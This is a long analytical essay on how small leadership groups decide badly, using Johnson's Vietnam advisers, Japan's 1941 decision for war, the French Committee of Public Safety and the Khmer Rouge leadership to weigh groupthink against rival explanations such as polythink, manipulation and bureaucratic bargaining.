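Bombing did not stop the Viet Cong's advance, and in June General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked for 44 battalions, 34 of them American. On 1 July Johnson received four competing papers. McNamara supported Westmoreland's request and wanted to call up the reserves. Rusk insisted on keeping the commitment to South Vietnam. William Bundy proposed holding American forces at about 85,000 for the summer and seeing how they did. Ball (1965) warned in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* that no number of foreign troops could guarantee victory, and urged Johnson to limit the commitment and look for a settlement.

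McGeorge Bundy told Johnson to listen hard to Ball "and then reject his proposal". Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, quote this advice alongside a telephone call in which Johnson sounds doubtful. He told McNamara that the papers had depressed him, and asked whether the United States could be sure of winning even if it used everything it had, or whether a few guerrillas could keep the war going indefinitely. He admitted that when he asked Congress for the Tonkin resolution, he had not intended to send so many ground troops.

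A week later Rusk and McNamara met a panel of eminent outsiders, part of a larger circle of former officials, generals and bankers who became known as the Wise Men. William Bundy's summary, held by George Washington University (1965), records that most of them thought Johnson should send whatever combat forces the war required. Arthur Larson, who had worked for Eisenhower, disagreed. He wanted to involve the United Nations, and asked whether "success" would be much better than what the United States could get by negotiating now. No other panel member accepted his basic argument. Still, the panel did not expect a quick victory. John McCloy, a former high commissioner in Germany, thought that even defeating the Viet Cong's current offensive would probably not make North Vietnam negotiate.

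The fullest debate took place on 21 July. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* show that before Johnson arrived, the officials were discussing how to present the troop increase to Congress, and one suggested that Rusk issue a "statement of total unanimity". Johnson then came in and asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan. Ball called the plan a perilous voyage, but added that he would support whatever Johnson decided. When Johnson asked about discussing the alternative fully, Ball replied, "I have had my day in court."

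Johnson heard Ball again that afternoon. Ball predicted a long war that the United States could not win, and used a chart from the Korean War to show how casualties might affect public support. He proposed making demands that South Vietnam's government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that South Vietnam would then fall under North Vietnamese control. Johnson asked whether this would break the word of three presidents and make the United States look like a paper tiger. Ball answered that it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to lose to guerrillas.

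The others all rejected Ball's plan. Bundy granted that much of Ball's analysis was correct, but said the plan would mean a radical change without evidence that one was needed. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to appeasing Hitler at Munich. Johnson asked several of the right questions, including why North Vietnam would not match an extra 100,000 American troops with 100,000 of its own. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. He put the chance of North Vietnam sending more men at 50–50.

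Ball probably could not have won this debate. Four days earlier, McNamara's deputy had cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson intended to approve the 34 American battalions. On 28 July Johnson announced that forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow if necessary, but he did not call up the reserves.

Ball stayed in the government until September 1966 and kept writing memoranda. According to the National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*, Johnson encouraged this, confident that Ball would support the war in public. Ball's opposition therefore did Johnson very little harm and let him say that he had heard the other side. Ball also weakened his position by warning of dangers that never came about. In his January 1966 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, he predicted that sustained bombing would probably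 lead to war with China. Johnson resumed the bombing six days later, and China did not enter the war. Such steps were adding up to a much larger war, but Read agreed in 1967 that each one that brought no disaster made people who warned about the next less convincing.

### The reversal of March 1968

McNamara had lost faith in the war by 1 November 1967, when he sent Johnson a memorandum recommending that he stop bombing the North and send no more troops. The next day the Wise Men heard optimistic briefings and advised Johnson to continue. Nobody had shown them the memorandum. By the end of the month Johnson had arranged for McNamara to leave and run the World Bank.

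At the end of January 1968, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. They suffered terrible losses, but Americans had been hearing that the enemy was nearly exhausted. The military then asked for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson gave the request to Clark Clifford, a lawyer and old friend who was replacing McNamara. Clifford had privately warned him against a large ground war in 1965 but had supported the war since then. He asked the Joint Chiefs how many more men they would need beyond the 206,000 and how long victory would take. They could not tell him, and he began to argue for a way out.

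Clifford also encouraged Johnson to consult the Wise Men again. On 25 March they heard from three officials below the top level, who were much gloomier than the briefers in November. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out that by the military's own casualty figures, the enemy should have had almost no soldiers left. Most of the group now favoured disengagement, including Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, who had vehemently opposed taking the war to the United Nations in 1965, and McGeorge Bundy, who had left the government.

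On 31 March Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run for re-election. He sent only a small fraction of the troops requested. Clifford and the Wise Men probably affected the timing and tone of the speech, but Rusk had already suggested a partial bombing halt early in March. Johnson had also nearly lost the New Hampshire primary, Robert Kennedy was challenging him, and a run on gold was threatening the dollar. The offensive had changed both the advisers' minds and Johnson's political position.

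### Groupthink or politics?

Janis argued that the inner circle's wish to stay united kept it from facing the evidence that its policy was failing. Members who doubted the war learned to limit themselves to acceptable criticisms, and those who went further left one by one. Read's description of the lunches supports this. The decisions of 1965 fit Janis's argument less well, because Johnson made them when the lunches were irregular and after he had heard strong objections in larger meetings.

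In *Planning a Tragedy* (1982), the political scientist Larry Berman argued that Johnson had made up his mind before the July meetings and held them largely to show that he had considered every option. Berman thought Johnson chose a limited escalation to protect the Great Society, his programme of laws on health, education and poverty, because calling up the reserves would have started a debate that could delay it. Francis Bator, who had worked for Johnson, makes a similar case in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, saying Johnson believed that Congress would have killed the programme if he had backed away from Vietnam. Kramer's reanalysis of Janis's cases also gives politics more weight than group loyalty.

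This explains, as groupthink does not, why Johnson escalated while doubting that he could win and why he refused the reserves that McNamara wanted. But Humphrey's memorandum shows that politics left him more than one choice. Johnson may have exaggerated the political danger of withdrawal, and a group less committed to the war might have challenged that judgment.

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts went further in *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979). They argued that officials gave successive presidents a fair range of opinions and realistic estimates of the odds. The presidents wanted above all not to lose South Vietnam, and each did roughly the minimum needed to prevent this while he was in office. The government prevented it for two decades, with enormous losses. On this account, better meetings would have made little difference unless they had led someone to question the aim. Ball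 did question it and was heard, but he did not change the policy. The argument sets a low standard, because a system can give a president what he wants and still fail to make him compare its value with the likely losses.

*How Presidents Test Reality* (1989), by John Burke and Fred Greenstein, compares Johnson's decisions on Vietnam in 1965 with Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to intervene at Dien Bien Phu. Eisenhower had a planning board that prepared papers for the National Security Council, and he chaired 329 of the council's 366 meetings, according to the official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*. Burke and Greenstein found that his advisers debated the options in front of him more rigorously than Johnson's did. Johnson heard many opinions, but often separately, and his staff did not systematically test them against one another. Even Bundy did not always know what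 other aides were telling the president about Vietnam.

The two decisions differed in more than procedure. In 1954 the war was France's, and the French were losing it, whereas in 1965 Americans were already fighting and three presidents had made promises. Bundy thought Eisenhower found it easier to overrule generals because he had outranked them as commander of the Allied armies in Europe. Smith records that people who had seen Eisenhower's system at work complained that it was slow and overloaded with paperwork, so much of its success may have been due to Eisenhower himself.

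### Do groups throw good money after bad?

Vietnam is a standard example of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been spent on it. *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Whyte, 1993) tested whether groups are more prone to this than individuals. As Kugler and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read about failing projects that had already absorbed a great deal of money. Investing more was a mistake, because it might rescue a project but would more probably increase the loss. Groups made that mistake more often than individuals did.

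Majority voting could produce some of this difference, because it magnifies members' existing leanings. This would lead groups to escalate more when most people are already tempted to, and less when most are not.

In an experiment that Max Bazerman and colleagues reported in 1984, groups, like individuals, put more money into a disappointing investment if they had chosen it themselves. This may help explain why Clifford could ask basic questions in 1968. He had supported the war, but he had not recommended the earlier troop increases as secretary of defense. McNamara is a counterexample, because he turned against a policy for which he was more responsible than almost anyone except Johnson.

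The experiments also leave out the effect of past promises, which mattered to Johnson. Money already spent in the laboratory should have no bearing on the next decision, but allies and voters may punish a president who breaks his promises. In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's aides, described 70% of the American aim as avoiding a humiliating defeat. Each new commitment made that defeat more humiliating, so escalation could look reasonable at every step, even to someone who ignored past costs.

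### What Johnson might have done alone

Johnson's private views are better documented than those of most rulers because he recorded his telephone calls. In May 1964 he told Bundy that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for or that the United States could get out. He held both opinions before the major decisions and before the first lunch in Smith's account. The group therefore probably did not push him into a war he would have avoided alone.

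Johnson was often more cautious than his advisers about the size of the war. He did not retaliate for an attack on an American air base just before the 1964 election, and he kept the bombing more limited than the air force wanted. The advisers could still have made withdrawal easier. Bundy later said that he and McNamara would have gone along if Johnson had sided with Ball in 1965. But Johnson would have had to overrule most of his senior advisers, and Bundy recalled that the opponents of escalation could offer no plan that avoided "the Americans getting licked".

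The group probably did more harm in 1966 and 1967, when the same few people met every week to choose targets and seldom reconsidered the war. Even then, one adviser's dissent was not enough to change Johnson's course. McNamara's advice in November 1967 was close to what Clifford recommended four months later, but McNamara gave it before the Tet offensive.

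## Other explanations of failure in small leadership groups

Johnson's advisers argued more than groupthink would suggest, and some ruling groups are far more divided than his was. Political scientists have suggested several other reasons why capable people make bad decisions together. Members may be too divided to settle on a policy, or too new to one another to object. They may care more about their own departments than about the policy as a whole, or one member may be steering the others.

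### Too divided to decide

Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne's *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* (2016) uses the name polythink for a group so divided that it decides incoherently or not at all. The book places groupthink and polythink at opposite ends of a continuum, with good decision-making usually somewhere in the middle. Members of a polythink group disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it, often because they represent rival departments or parties. They leak to the press, keep information from one another and describe options in ways that help their own side. If the group decides at all, it settles for the little its members can agree on.

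A divided group may consider as few options as a united one. A leader who faces too many competing proposals may discard some just to keep the discussion manageable, and then refuse to reopen the question for fear of restarting old quarrels.

One of Mintz and Wayne's cases is the withdrawal from Iraq. As a candidate, Barack Obama had promised to bring the troops home in 16 months, while some commanders wanted 23. As president he chose 19, mainly, in their account, to balance the two sides. That choice is weak evidence of failure, because if both figures were honest estimates of how long a safe withdrawal would take, a figure near the average was sensible. Compromise does more damage when the middle option has faults that neither original option had, as at the Bay of Pigs.

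Obama's policy towards Iran in 2009 is a better example. He had campaigned on engaging with Iran, but his administration was deeply divided over when to talk, with whom and about what. It fell back on containment, which needed no new agreement because it was already the policy. In his second term, a more united team pursued a new diplomatic approach. Iran had also elected a new president by then, so the change of team may not fully explain the shift.

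### Too new to object

Eric Stern's newgroup syndrome applies to groups that have just formed. Members who have not worked together before do not know how much disagreement the leader will accept, whose opinion carries weight, or whose job it is to question a plan. They look to the leader for cues and defer to anyone who seems to know the subject. A member with doubts can't tell whether the others are silent because they have checked the plan or because they are unsure too. Stern's main case, in 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius's *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), is Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs.

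Janis thought that closeness stifles criticism, which implies that the danger grows as members get to know one another. Stern's account implies that the danger can be greatest when a group is new. Carrie Leana's experiment fits Stern's account better, because groups that were not cohesive censored themselves more. The improvement in Kennedy's group by October 1962 also fits Stern's account, but Janis's explanation, that Kennedy had changed the procedure, fits the improvement equally well. New governments also tend to be inexperienced, so the most useful cases for separating newness from inexperience would be groups of experienced officials who had never worked together.

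### Steered by one member

A group's choice can shift even when no member's preferences have changed. Maoz (1990), in *Framing the National Interest*, argues that this often happens because one member manipulates the process, for example by controlling the order in which the group considers its options.

Suppose three ministers are choosing between an attack, a blockade and negotiations. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers the blockade, then negotiations, then the attack. The third prefers negotiations, then the attack, then the blockade. If the chairman has them vote first between the attack and the blockade, the attack wins, but it then loses to negotiations. If they vote first between the blockade and negotiations, the blockade wins and then loses to the attack. A chairman who knows their preferences can therefore get either an attack or negotiations by choosing the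 order of the votes, without persuading anybody. The ministers could defend themselves by voting strategically, but in experiments that Maoz cites, people did so only about 30% of the time.

Another method is to control who takes part. Paul Hoyt and Jean Garrison studied manipulation among President Carter's advisers. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the mission to rescue the hostages in Iran, and Carter kept him out of the discussions when he decided to attempt it. Tetlock and colleagues classified the decision as careful, but a discussion can look careful partly because the main opponent is missing.

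Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 shows how a member of a group can change the situation so that his colleagues have little choice but to go along. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, and Menachem Begin, the prime minister, wanted a large operation against the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In December 1981 most of the cabinet flatly rejected the plan. Maoz cites an account of at least five more failed attempts to win support for an invasion. In April the ministers agreed only to a large air strike. Sharon and Begin hoped the PLO would respond by shelling Israeli villages heavily enough to persuade the doubters, but it did not. In May a majority supported a limited invasion, but seven of the 18 ministers voted against it and the plan was shelved again.

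After the invasion began in June, Sharon repeatedly ordered advances that the cabinet had not approved and would almost certainly have refused. Once the troops had moved, ministers approved further steps against their better judgment. A minister who would have voted against an advance may still vote to protect soldiers who have already made it. The cabinet's decisions were much riskier in June than in December, but this does not show that discussion had made the ministers bolder.

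### Speaking for a department

The theory of bureaucratic bargaining, which Graham Allison helped develop, treats a government's policy as the outcome of deals between officials who speak for their organisations. Hermann, Stein and colleagues point out in *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid* (2001) that a committee member may admire his colleagues and still be more loyal to his home department, which controls his promotion and pay. They expect a group to end in deadlock if it has no accepted rule for settling disagreements.

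Where every member has a veto, members can reach agreement by logrolling, which means trading support for one another's projects. Suppose an army and a navy each propose a campaign that is worth 5 to the service proposing it but takes fuel and steel worth 3 from the other. Each would veto the other's campaign if it were proposed alone. If they approve both, each gains 2. The country then fights two campaigns, although each service would have preferred to fight only its own. If the two campaigns together also provoke a third country, and each service loses a further 3 as a result, both end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

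### Japan's road to war in 1941

Japan came close to this in 1941. Its leaders attacked the United States, a far stronger country, though no dictator ordered it and they did not really agree among themselves. The cabinet and the general staffs of the army and navy advised the emperor separately, and the prime minister could not command the military. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, explains that one dissenting minister could block a cabinet decision, and that a cabinet that failed to agree had to resign. The government and the general staffs made many of their joint decisions in regular liaison conferences. To avoid a veto, they adopted documents that included both sides of an argument and put off the real choice.

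The policy of 2 July, ten days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, is a good example. The army wanted to be ready to attack the Soviet Union from the east. The navy firmly opposed this, but both services wanted bases in southern French Indochina. The document endorsed ending the war in China, advancing south and dealing with the north as circumstances allowed, and left specific measures for later.

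It also contained a promise not to shrink from war with Britain and the United States. According to Moriyama, this was a bluff to win over the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke. Matsuoka had refused to negotiate for the bases unless the services planned to capture Singapore, apparently because he knew they were not prepared to go that far and wanted to restrain them. Most army and navy leaders were not ready for war with the Western powers, but the services answered his demand with extreme language of their own, which became national policy.

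The army and navy had wrongly judged that they could avoid a decisive confrontation by leaving British and Dutch territory alone. After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in practice cut off its oil. Requiring everybody's consent usually favours doing nothing, but now Japan's oil reserves shrank with every month of indecision. In September the leaders agreed to keep negotiating while they prepared for war, and to decide in early October.

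On 12 October the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, called four ministers to his house. JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical documents, describes a record in which the foreign minister argued that an agreement was still possible. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, would not withdraw from China. The navy minister doubted that Japan could win but left the decision to Konoe. The navy had spent years demanding ships and steel for a war with America, and could not easily admit that it was unable to fight one. Konoe resigned four days later and Tojo replaced him. In early November Tojo's foreign and finance ministers argued against war late into the night, then gave way the next day. The final decision came on 1 December, after the United States had demanded full withdrawal from China and Indochina.

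### Logrolling, fear of loss or polarization?

Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), attributed Japan's expansion to logrolling among the army, the navy and other interests, which produced more expansion than any one of them wanted. Saito (2015), in the Japanese article *A Political-Economy Analysis of the Outbreak of War between Japan and the United States*, also stresses organisational interests and the structure of government. This kind of explanation fits the July document very well. It fits the autumn less well, because the participants should abandon a bargain once they can see that it will probably ruin them all.

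Fear of loss may explain why Japan's leaders chose war. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the leaders' discussions and found that the riskiness of their recommendations depended on the reference point they used. By the end, the leaders saw only a choice between losses, and war offered some chance of avoiding a loss that otherwise looked certain. Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly weaken without a dangerous operation.

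Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, objects that Levi and Whyte treated the conference as one decision-maker, although its members represented organisations with different interests. Levi and Whyte also used only discussions from July onwards, which makes it hard to separate fear of loss from groupthink. Kobayashi instead treats the army as the decision-maker, because its refusal to leave China was enough to prevent a settlement. Tojo gave a clear statement of escalation of commitment on 5 November, when he insisted that the million troops Japan had sent to China, the dead and wounded, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen had to bear fruit.

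But Kobayashi's solution partly shares this problem. He justifies treating the army as one decision-maker by saying that its members were alike, but he also reports that its planners split in 1937 over whether to widen the war in China. In 1938 the general staff considered gradually reducing its forces there if the war was not over by the end of 1940, but then gave way to field commanders.

Other writers blame the group itself. Tsuneki (2019), in *Introducing "Risk Choice and Democracy"*, describes how the historians Makino Kuniaki and Inoue Toshikazu connect Japan's lack of leadership with its choice of a high-risk option. Makino has also invoked group polarization, which should have made members more convinced that war was right, but the evidence that it did is poor. Saito (2014), in *The Conflict between Realism and Liberalism*, finds that the leaders never became optimistic about a war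 with America. When the emperor asked about a long war at the end of July, Nagano replied that he could not count on winning it, although he had promised victory in his own papers. Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's book on the decision, describes leaders who avoided confronting one another and kept quiet about their doubts when it mattered.

Bargaining probably contributed most to bringing Japan to the crisis, and fear of loss contributed most to its going to war. It is harder to say whether a single ruler would have stopped short of war. Konoe evidently thought more concentrated authority would help. In August he proposed a meeting with President Roosevelt, planning to have the emperor approve any compromise by edict before opponents could block it. But concentrated authority did not keep Hitler, who needed nobody's consent, from also declaring war on the United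 States on 11 December.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things about what a historian should find in a group's minutes.

| Explanation | Expected in the minutes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Few objections; shared confidence in the favoured plan | Members knowingly hid serious doubts |
| Polythink | Open conflict about the problem and the options; vague or postponed decisions | Members agreed on the aim and made a clear choice |
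| Newgroup syndrome | Deference to the leader and apparent experts, fading at later meetings | Members deferred just as much after years together |
| Manipulation | Choices that change with the order or wording of options; opponents absent | The result was the same whoever set the agenda |
| Bureaucratic bargaining | Members defending departmental positions; something for each department in the decision | Members often sided against their own departments |
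| Group polarization | New arguments for the side most members already favoured; growing conviction | Private opinions did not change |
| Risk-seeking under loss | Members describing every safe option as a certain loss | Members took the same risk when they expected gains |

Minutes can mislead, though, because ministers often make their deals before a meeting and a manipulator has good reason to keep his methods off the record. The account of the October meeting at Konoe's house centres on Tojo's speech, so it is a better guide to the army's position than to the navy's hesitation.

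A more basic objection is that a historian who has one label for groups that agree and another for groups that quarrel can explain any failure afterwards. This objection is serious in Japan's case, because Kobayashi thinks the liaison conferences were probably groupthink, while the contradictory documents Moriyama describes look much more like polythink.

Mintz and Wayne reply that they classify a group by how it decides, regardless of the outcome. Polythink requires real disagreement and most of the symptoms, not just a variety of opinions, and a critic can refute the diagnosis by showing that groupthink fits better. They also propose listing the options each member considers and the criteria he uses, then measuring how far the lists overlap. There is no overlap if, for example, one minister compares an air strike with a blockade on military grounds while another compares sanctions with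 talks by their effect on allies.

This makes the theory easier to test, but classifying groups still requires a good deal of judgment. Two ministers can consider the same options by the same criteria and still disagree bitterly. Mintz and Wayne describe eight symptoms. If each occurred independently in half of all successful groups, 36% of those groups would have at least five. They also call polythink "productive" when a leader turns the disagreement into a good decision, so the classification depends partly on the outcome. They recommend comparing pairs of cases with good and bad outcomes, which is the research most likely to establish whether divided groups fail more often.

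## The Committee of Public Safety and the Khmer Rouge leadership

Japan's leaders chose a war with other countries, while the ruling groups of revolutionary France and Khmer Rouge Cambodia killed large numbers of their own citizens and eventually some of their own members. In France, the leaders' fear of one another probably caused part of this killing, mainly the executions of politicians. The Cambodian records are much poorer, and two or three men may have made the most lethal decisions without the rest of the group.

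### France, September 1793 to July 1794

The National Convention, the elected assembly of the new French Republic, created the Committee of Public Safety in April 1793, when France was losing a war against several foreign powers, the Vendée region in the west was in revolt, and the towns were short of food. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Committee of Public Safety*, the Committee began as a war council of nine members, later twelve, whom the Convention was supposed to elect every month. From late September until the following July, the Convention kept renewing the same men, except for one whom his colleagues had sent to the guillotine.

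*Twelve Who Ruled*, Palmer's classic history of the Committee, treats it as the prototype of modern dictatorships. Woloch (2004), in his foreword to the book's Princeton Classic Edition, says the members argued among themselves and then united behind their decisions. In September 1793 the Committee brought in Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois and Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, two of the most extreme deputies, to keep them from attacking it from outside.

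The members of the Committee of Public Safety divided the work. Lazare Carnot ran the armies, Robert Lindet managed food supplies, Bertrand Barère often spoke for the Committee in the Convention, and Maximilien Robespierre was its main strategist. Orders usually carried several signatures, but Carnot later said that members signed one another's orders without reading them. He was defending himself at the time, but the volume of paperwork makes his claim believable. If he was right, three signatures on an arrest warrant do not show that three people had considered it.

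In 1935 the historian Donald Greer counted about 16,600 executions after a death sentence during the Terror. Killings without trial and deaths in prison probably bring the total to between 35,000 and 40,000, not counting the many more deaths in the Vendée war. Courts in the rebellious west passed more than half of the death sentences. Executions peaked in December 1793 and January 1794, at over 3,000 a month.

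Revolutionary leaders also killed one another, but this was a much smaller part of the Terror. Linton (2015) calls it the "politicians' terror" in *The Choices of Maximilien Robespierre*. A review in La Vie des idées (2014) notes that before October 1793 the radicals had expelled their opponents and executed the king but had not executed any fellow deputy. That month the Paris revolutionary court condemned 21 Girondins, the radicals' main rivals in the Convention. In March 1794 the Committee turned on the followers of Jacques Hébert, who wanted a harsher Terror. A week after their execution, it arrested Georges Danton and his friends, who wanted a milder one. Hérault de Séchelles, a member of the Committee, was executed with Danton.

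The Law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794) took away defendants' lawyers, let juries convict without hearing witnesses and made death the only punishment. The revolutionary court in Paris had sent 1,251 people to their deaths in the previous 14 months. In the next 47 days it sent 1,376, so the rate rose from about three a day to 29. Part of the increase came from cases moved to Paris when most provincial revolutionary courts closed that spring.

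The Committee had split by then. On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that some of its deputies were conspirators, but refused to name them. That night his supporters drove Collot and Billaud out of the Jacobin Club, the radicals' main society, with shouts of "To the guillotine!" The next day, 9 Thermidor in the revolutionary calendar, the Convention ordered Robespierre's arrest. He, his ally Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just and 106 others died within three days.

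### Cambodia, April 1975 to January 1979

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's Communists, won a civil war in April 1975. The party's Standing Committee became the country's real government, but its members hid their identities behind the word "Angkar" ("the organisation"). Cambodia and the United Nations later set up a court, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), which tried the surviving leaders.

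Lists of the Standing Committee's members vary slightly, but historians usually include these eight people. The dates for the three who fell from power come from the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018).

| Member | Main role | Fate before the regime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Pol Pot | Party secretary | Kept power |
| Nuon Chea | Deputy secretary | Kept power |
| Ieng Sary | Foreign minister | Kept power |
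| Son Sen | Head of the army's general staff | Kept power |
| Ta Mok | Secretary of the Southwest Zone | Kept power |
| Ruos Nhim | Secretary of the Northwest Zone | Arrested in May or June 1978, then killed |
| Sao Phim | Secretary of the East Zone | Killed himself in June 1978 |
| Vorn Vet | Economy minister | Arrested in late 1978, then killed |

The full committee does not seem to have met often. The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Standing Committee Minutes, March 11, 1976* (1976) list eight people at a meeting about the resignation of Norodom Sihanouk, the head of state. Only four of them are in the table, and none of the three zone secretaries attended. At least three of the eight, including Vorn Vet, later died in S-21, the party's secret prison in Phnom Penh.

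As soon as the Khmer Rouge took Phnom Penh, they drove out its whole population in the hottest part of the year. The ECCC's *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement* (2016) puts the number at two million or more, and adds that the regime later moved at least 300,000 to 400,000 people between rural areas. Nuon Chea admitted taking part in the decision to empty the city. It is less clear when the leaders decided or who else agreed. *A Well-Reasoned Opinion* (Cohen, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) points out that the trial judges placed the decision at a meeting in June 1974, then cited an expert who dated it to February 1975, then described the leaders approving the plan in April. The judges relied on one low-ranking witness to show that Khieu Samphan, who later became head of state, supported the plan in April. The witness said he had seen and heard the meeting from outside a shed.

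The party had always killed people it considered enemies, but it increasingly looked for them in its own ranks. In the Phnom Penh Post's *Expert*, the historian Steve Heder dates the change to the second half of 1976, when top leaders, including Pol Pot, Nuon Chea and Son Sen, decided to meet dissent in the party with "absolute methods". Purges spread through the North, Northwest and East zones, and S-21 alone killed at least 12,000 people. Just Security puts the regime's death toll at almost 2 million, about a quarter of the population. Demographers working for the tribunal estimated that about 800,000 of these deaths were violent. Hunger, disease and overwork caused most of the others.

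### Did discussion make them more extreme?

Group polarization would be a natural explanation, since both groups were committed revolutionaries who spent years talking mainly to one another. To test it, a historian would need to know what the members privately thought before and after their discussions. Robespierre tried to abolish the death penalty in May 1791, and three years later he defended the Law of 22 Prairial. But in between, the king tried to flee, war broke out and assassins killed two of his fellow deputies, so discussion is only one of many possible causes of the change in his views.

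Purges can also make a group look as if it has polarized when nobody has changed his mind. Suppose ten leaders rate their support for repression from 0 to 10, with five at 4 and five at 8. The average is 6. If the group kills three of the milder members, the average rises to 6.9. Both leaderships killed some of their milder members, though the French also killed Hébert's followers, who were among the harshest.

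The deputies' actions after Robespierre's death suggest that discussion had not convinced many of them. The Convention repealed the Law of 22 Prairial within a week of 9 Thermidor, and executions in Paris fell sharply. In the experiment with painful side effects, by contrast, men kept most of their increased boldness when they chose again in private. Deputies who had come to believe in the law would probably have defended it for longer. However, they also had a selfish reason to repeal it, because the law made it easier to put deputies on trial.

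Nobody can establish how much killing the Khmer Rouge leaders intended when they took power in April 1975. They were hardly moderate before then, since a party congress had reaffirmed the use of revolutionary violence in 1963. But the appeal judges found the evidence too weak to prove that the party had a policy in April 1975 of killing all the defeated government's soldiers. The leaders may have become more murderous over the next three years, or they may have intended much of the killing from the beginning.

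### Fear of being next

Linton argues that French revolutionary leaders had more reason to fear the Terror than most Parisians did. They could not admit their fear, because people took it as a sign of guilt. When Danton's friend Louis Legendre asked the Convention to let Danton speak in his own defence, Robespierre answered that anyone who trembled at that moment was guilty, and Legendre backed down.

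Timothy Tackett, in *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015), traced the growth of such fears in letters and diaries from the time. These are better evidence than the memoirs of survivors, who had a strong motive to say they had acted out of terror. Linton notes that Tackett's work shows the fear extended well beyond the leaders to the whole Convention.

Fear also explains Robespierre's fall. On 26 July he denounced conspirators without naming them, which gave everyone who had quarrelled with him a reason to strike first. If he had named six, the other deputies could have sacrificed them and felt safer. Fear had made deputies vote for earlier purges, and now it made them vote against the man they feared most. They remained afraid after his death and went on purging one another.

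Cambodia's leaders never managed anything similar, even as the purges reached the Standing Committee itself. One likely reason is that French deputies sat in the same hall and could see how many others were ready to act, whereas the Cambodian zone secretaries lived far apart. The tribunal's indictment, the *Closing Order* (2011), describes an office where Pol Pot and his staff decided which leaders would receive each incoming message. Pol Pot and Nuon Chea wrote to each other every day or two, but the other leaders had much less chance to compare what they knew.

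Forced confessions, as well as fear, kept the Cambodian purges going. Interrogators at S-21 tortured prisoners until they named others as traitors, and sent some of the confessions to the leaders. Suppose each prisoner names five new people and the police arrest a third of them. Each round of arrests will be 1.67 times as large as the one before, and the sixth will be nearly 13 times as large as the first. If each prisoner names only two people and the arrest rate stays the same, the purge will die out. A leader who reads fifty matching confessions may think he has fifty independent pieces of evidence, when they all come from interrogators looking for the same plot. Nuon Chea had less excuse for this mistake, because Heder found that some of the confessions copied to him had notes recording that the prisoners had talked under torture.

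### Proving commitment

Leaders who are not afraid may still try to outdo one another. Linton argues in *Choosing Terror* that the radicals had to prove their virtue by being ready to destroy their friends. The public watched them do this from the galleries of the Convention and the Jacobin Club. If competition drove them, they should have sounded harsher in public than in private.

Danton's case partly fits this. Billaud said in Thermidor that when he first denounced Danton in the Committee, Robespierre was furious and accused him of wanting to destroy the best patriots. Robespierre later led the attack on Danton in the Convention. But Billaud told this story while trying to bring Robespierre down. Someone afraid of looking like a traitor would also act much like someone who wants to look like a hero, so we might not be able to tell the two motives apart even from honest private letters.

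The Khmer Rouge leaders had no public gallery, and few Cambodians knew who they were, so any competition among them would have been for the approval of Pol Pot and Nuon Chea. Zone secretaries had to report their harvests to the centre, and some seem to have exaggerated them and handed over rice that their own people needed. They could have done this out of ambition or out of fear, since a secretary who reported a poor harvest risked being accused of sabotage.

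### The effect of war

War explains where the French executions took place better than it explains when. Most happened in regions that had rebelled, but the worst months came after the government had retaken Lyon and while it was destroying the main Vendée army. In Paris, executions continued at their highest rate after France's major victory over the Austrians at Fleurus on 26 June 1794. If military danger had been the main cause, the killing should have slowed with these victories.

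Cambodia was in conflict with Vietnam from May 1975, according to the ECCC, but the heaviest fighting came after the leaders had begun to purge the party. War better explains the 1978 purge of the East Zone, which bordered Vietnam. The Vietnamese army had invaded a few months earlier, and the leaders suspected local officials of helping the enemy. Even then, war was only partly an outside cause, because Khmer Rouge attacks on Vietnamese villages had helped provoke the invasion.

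Records of members' discussions would help most in distinguishing between these explanations, but neither group left many. The French Committee's orders fill most of a 28-volume collection, but it kept no minutes of its debates. The known minutes of the Cambodian Standing Committee cover August 1975 to June 1976, ending just before the purges widened, and do not always identify the speaker. In ECCC (2016), a memorandum on the evidence, prosecutors described an extract from an April 1977 meeting as a potentially unique record of the committee's decisions during the purges.

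### How collective were they?

If Robespierre and Pol Pot simply gave the orders, we can learn little about groups from either case. This objection is fairly weak for France. Robespierre had more prestige than any of his colleagues, but as Linton points out, he never held the kind of power that Stalin did, and a vote of the Convention was enough to bring him down. He also stayed away from most of the Committee's meetings in July 1794, when executions in Paris were at their height. He was more responsible for the law behind those executions, which he prepared with his ally Georges Couthon. Other members later said that they had not been consulted, though they had an obvious motive to say so.

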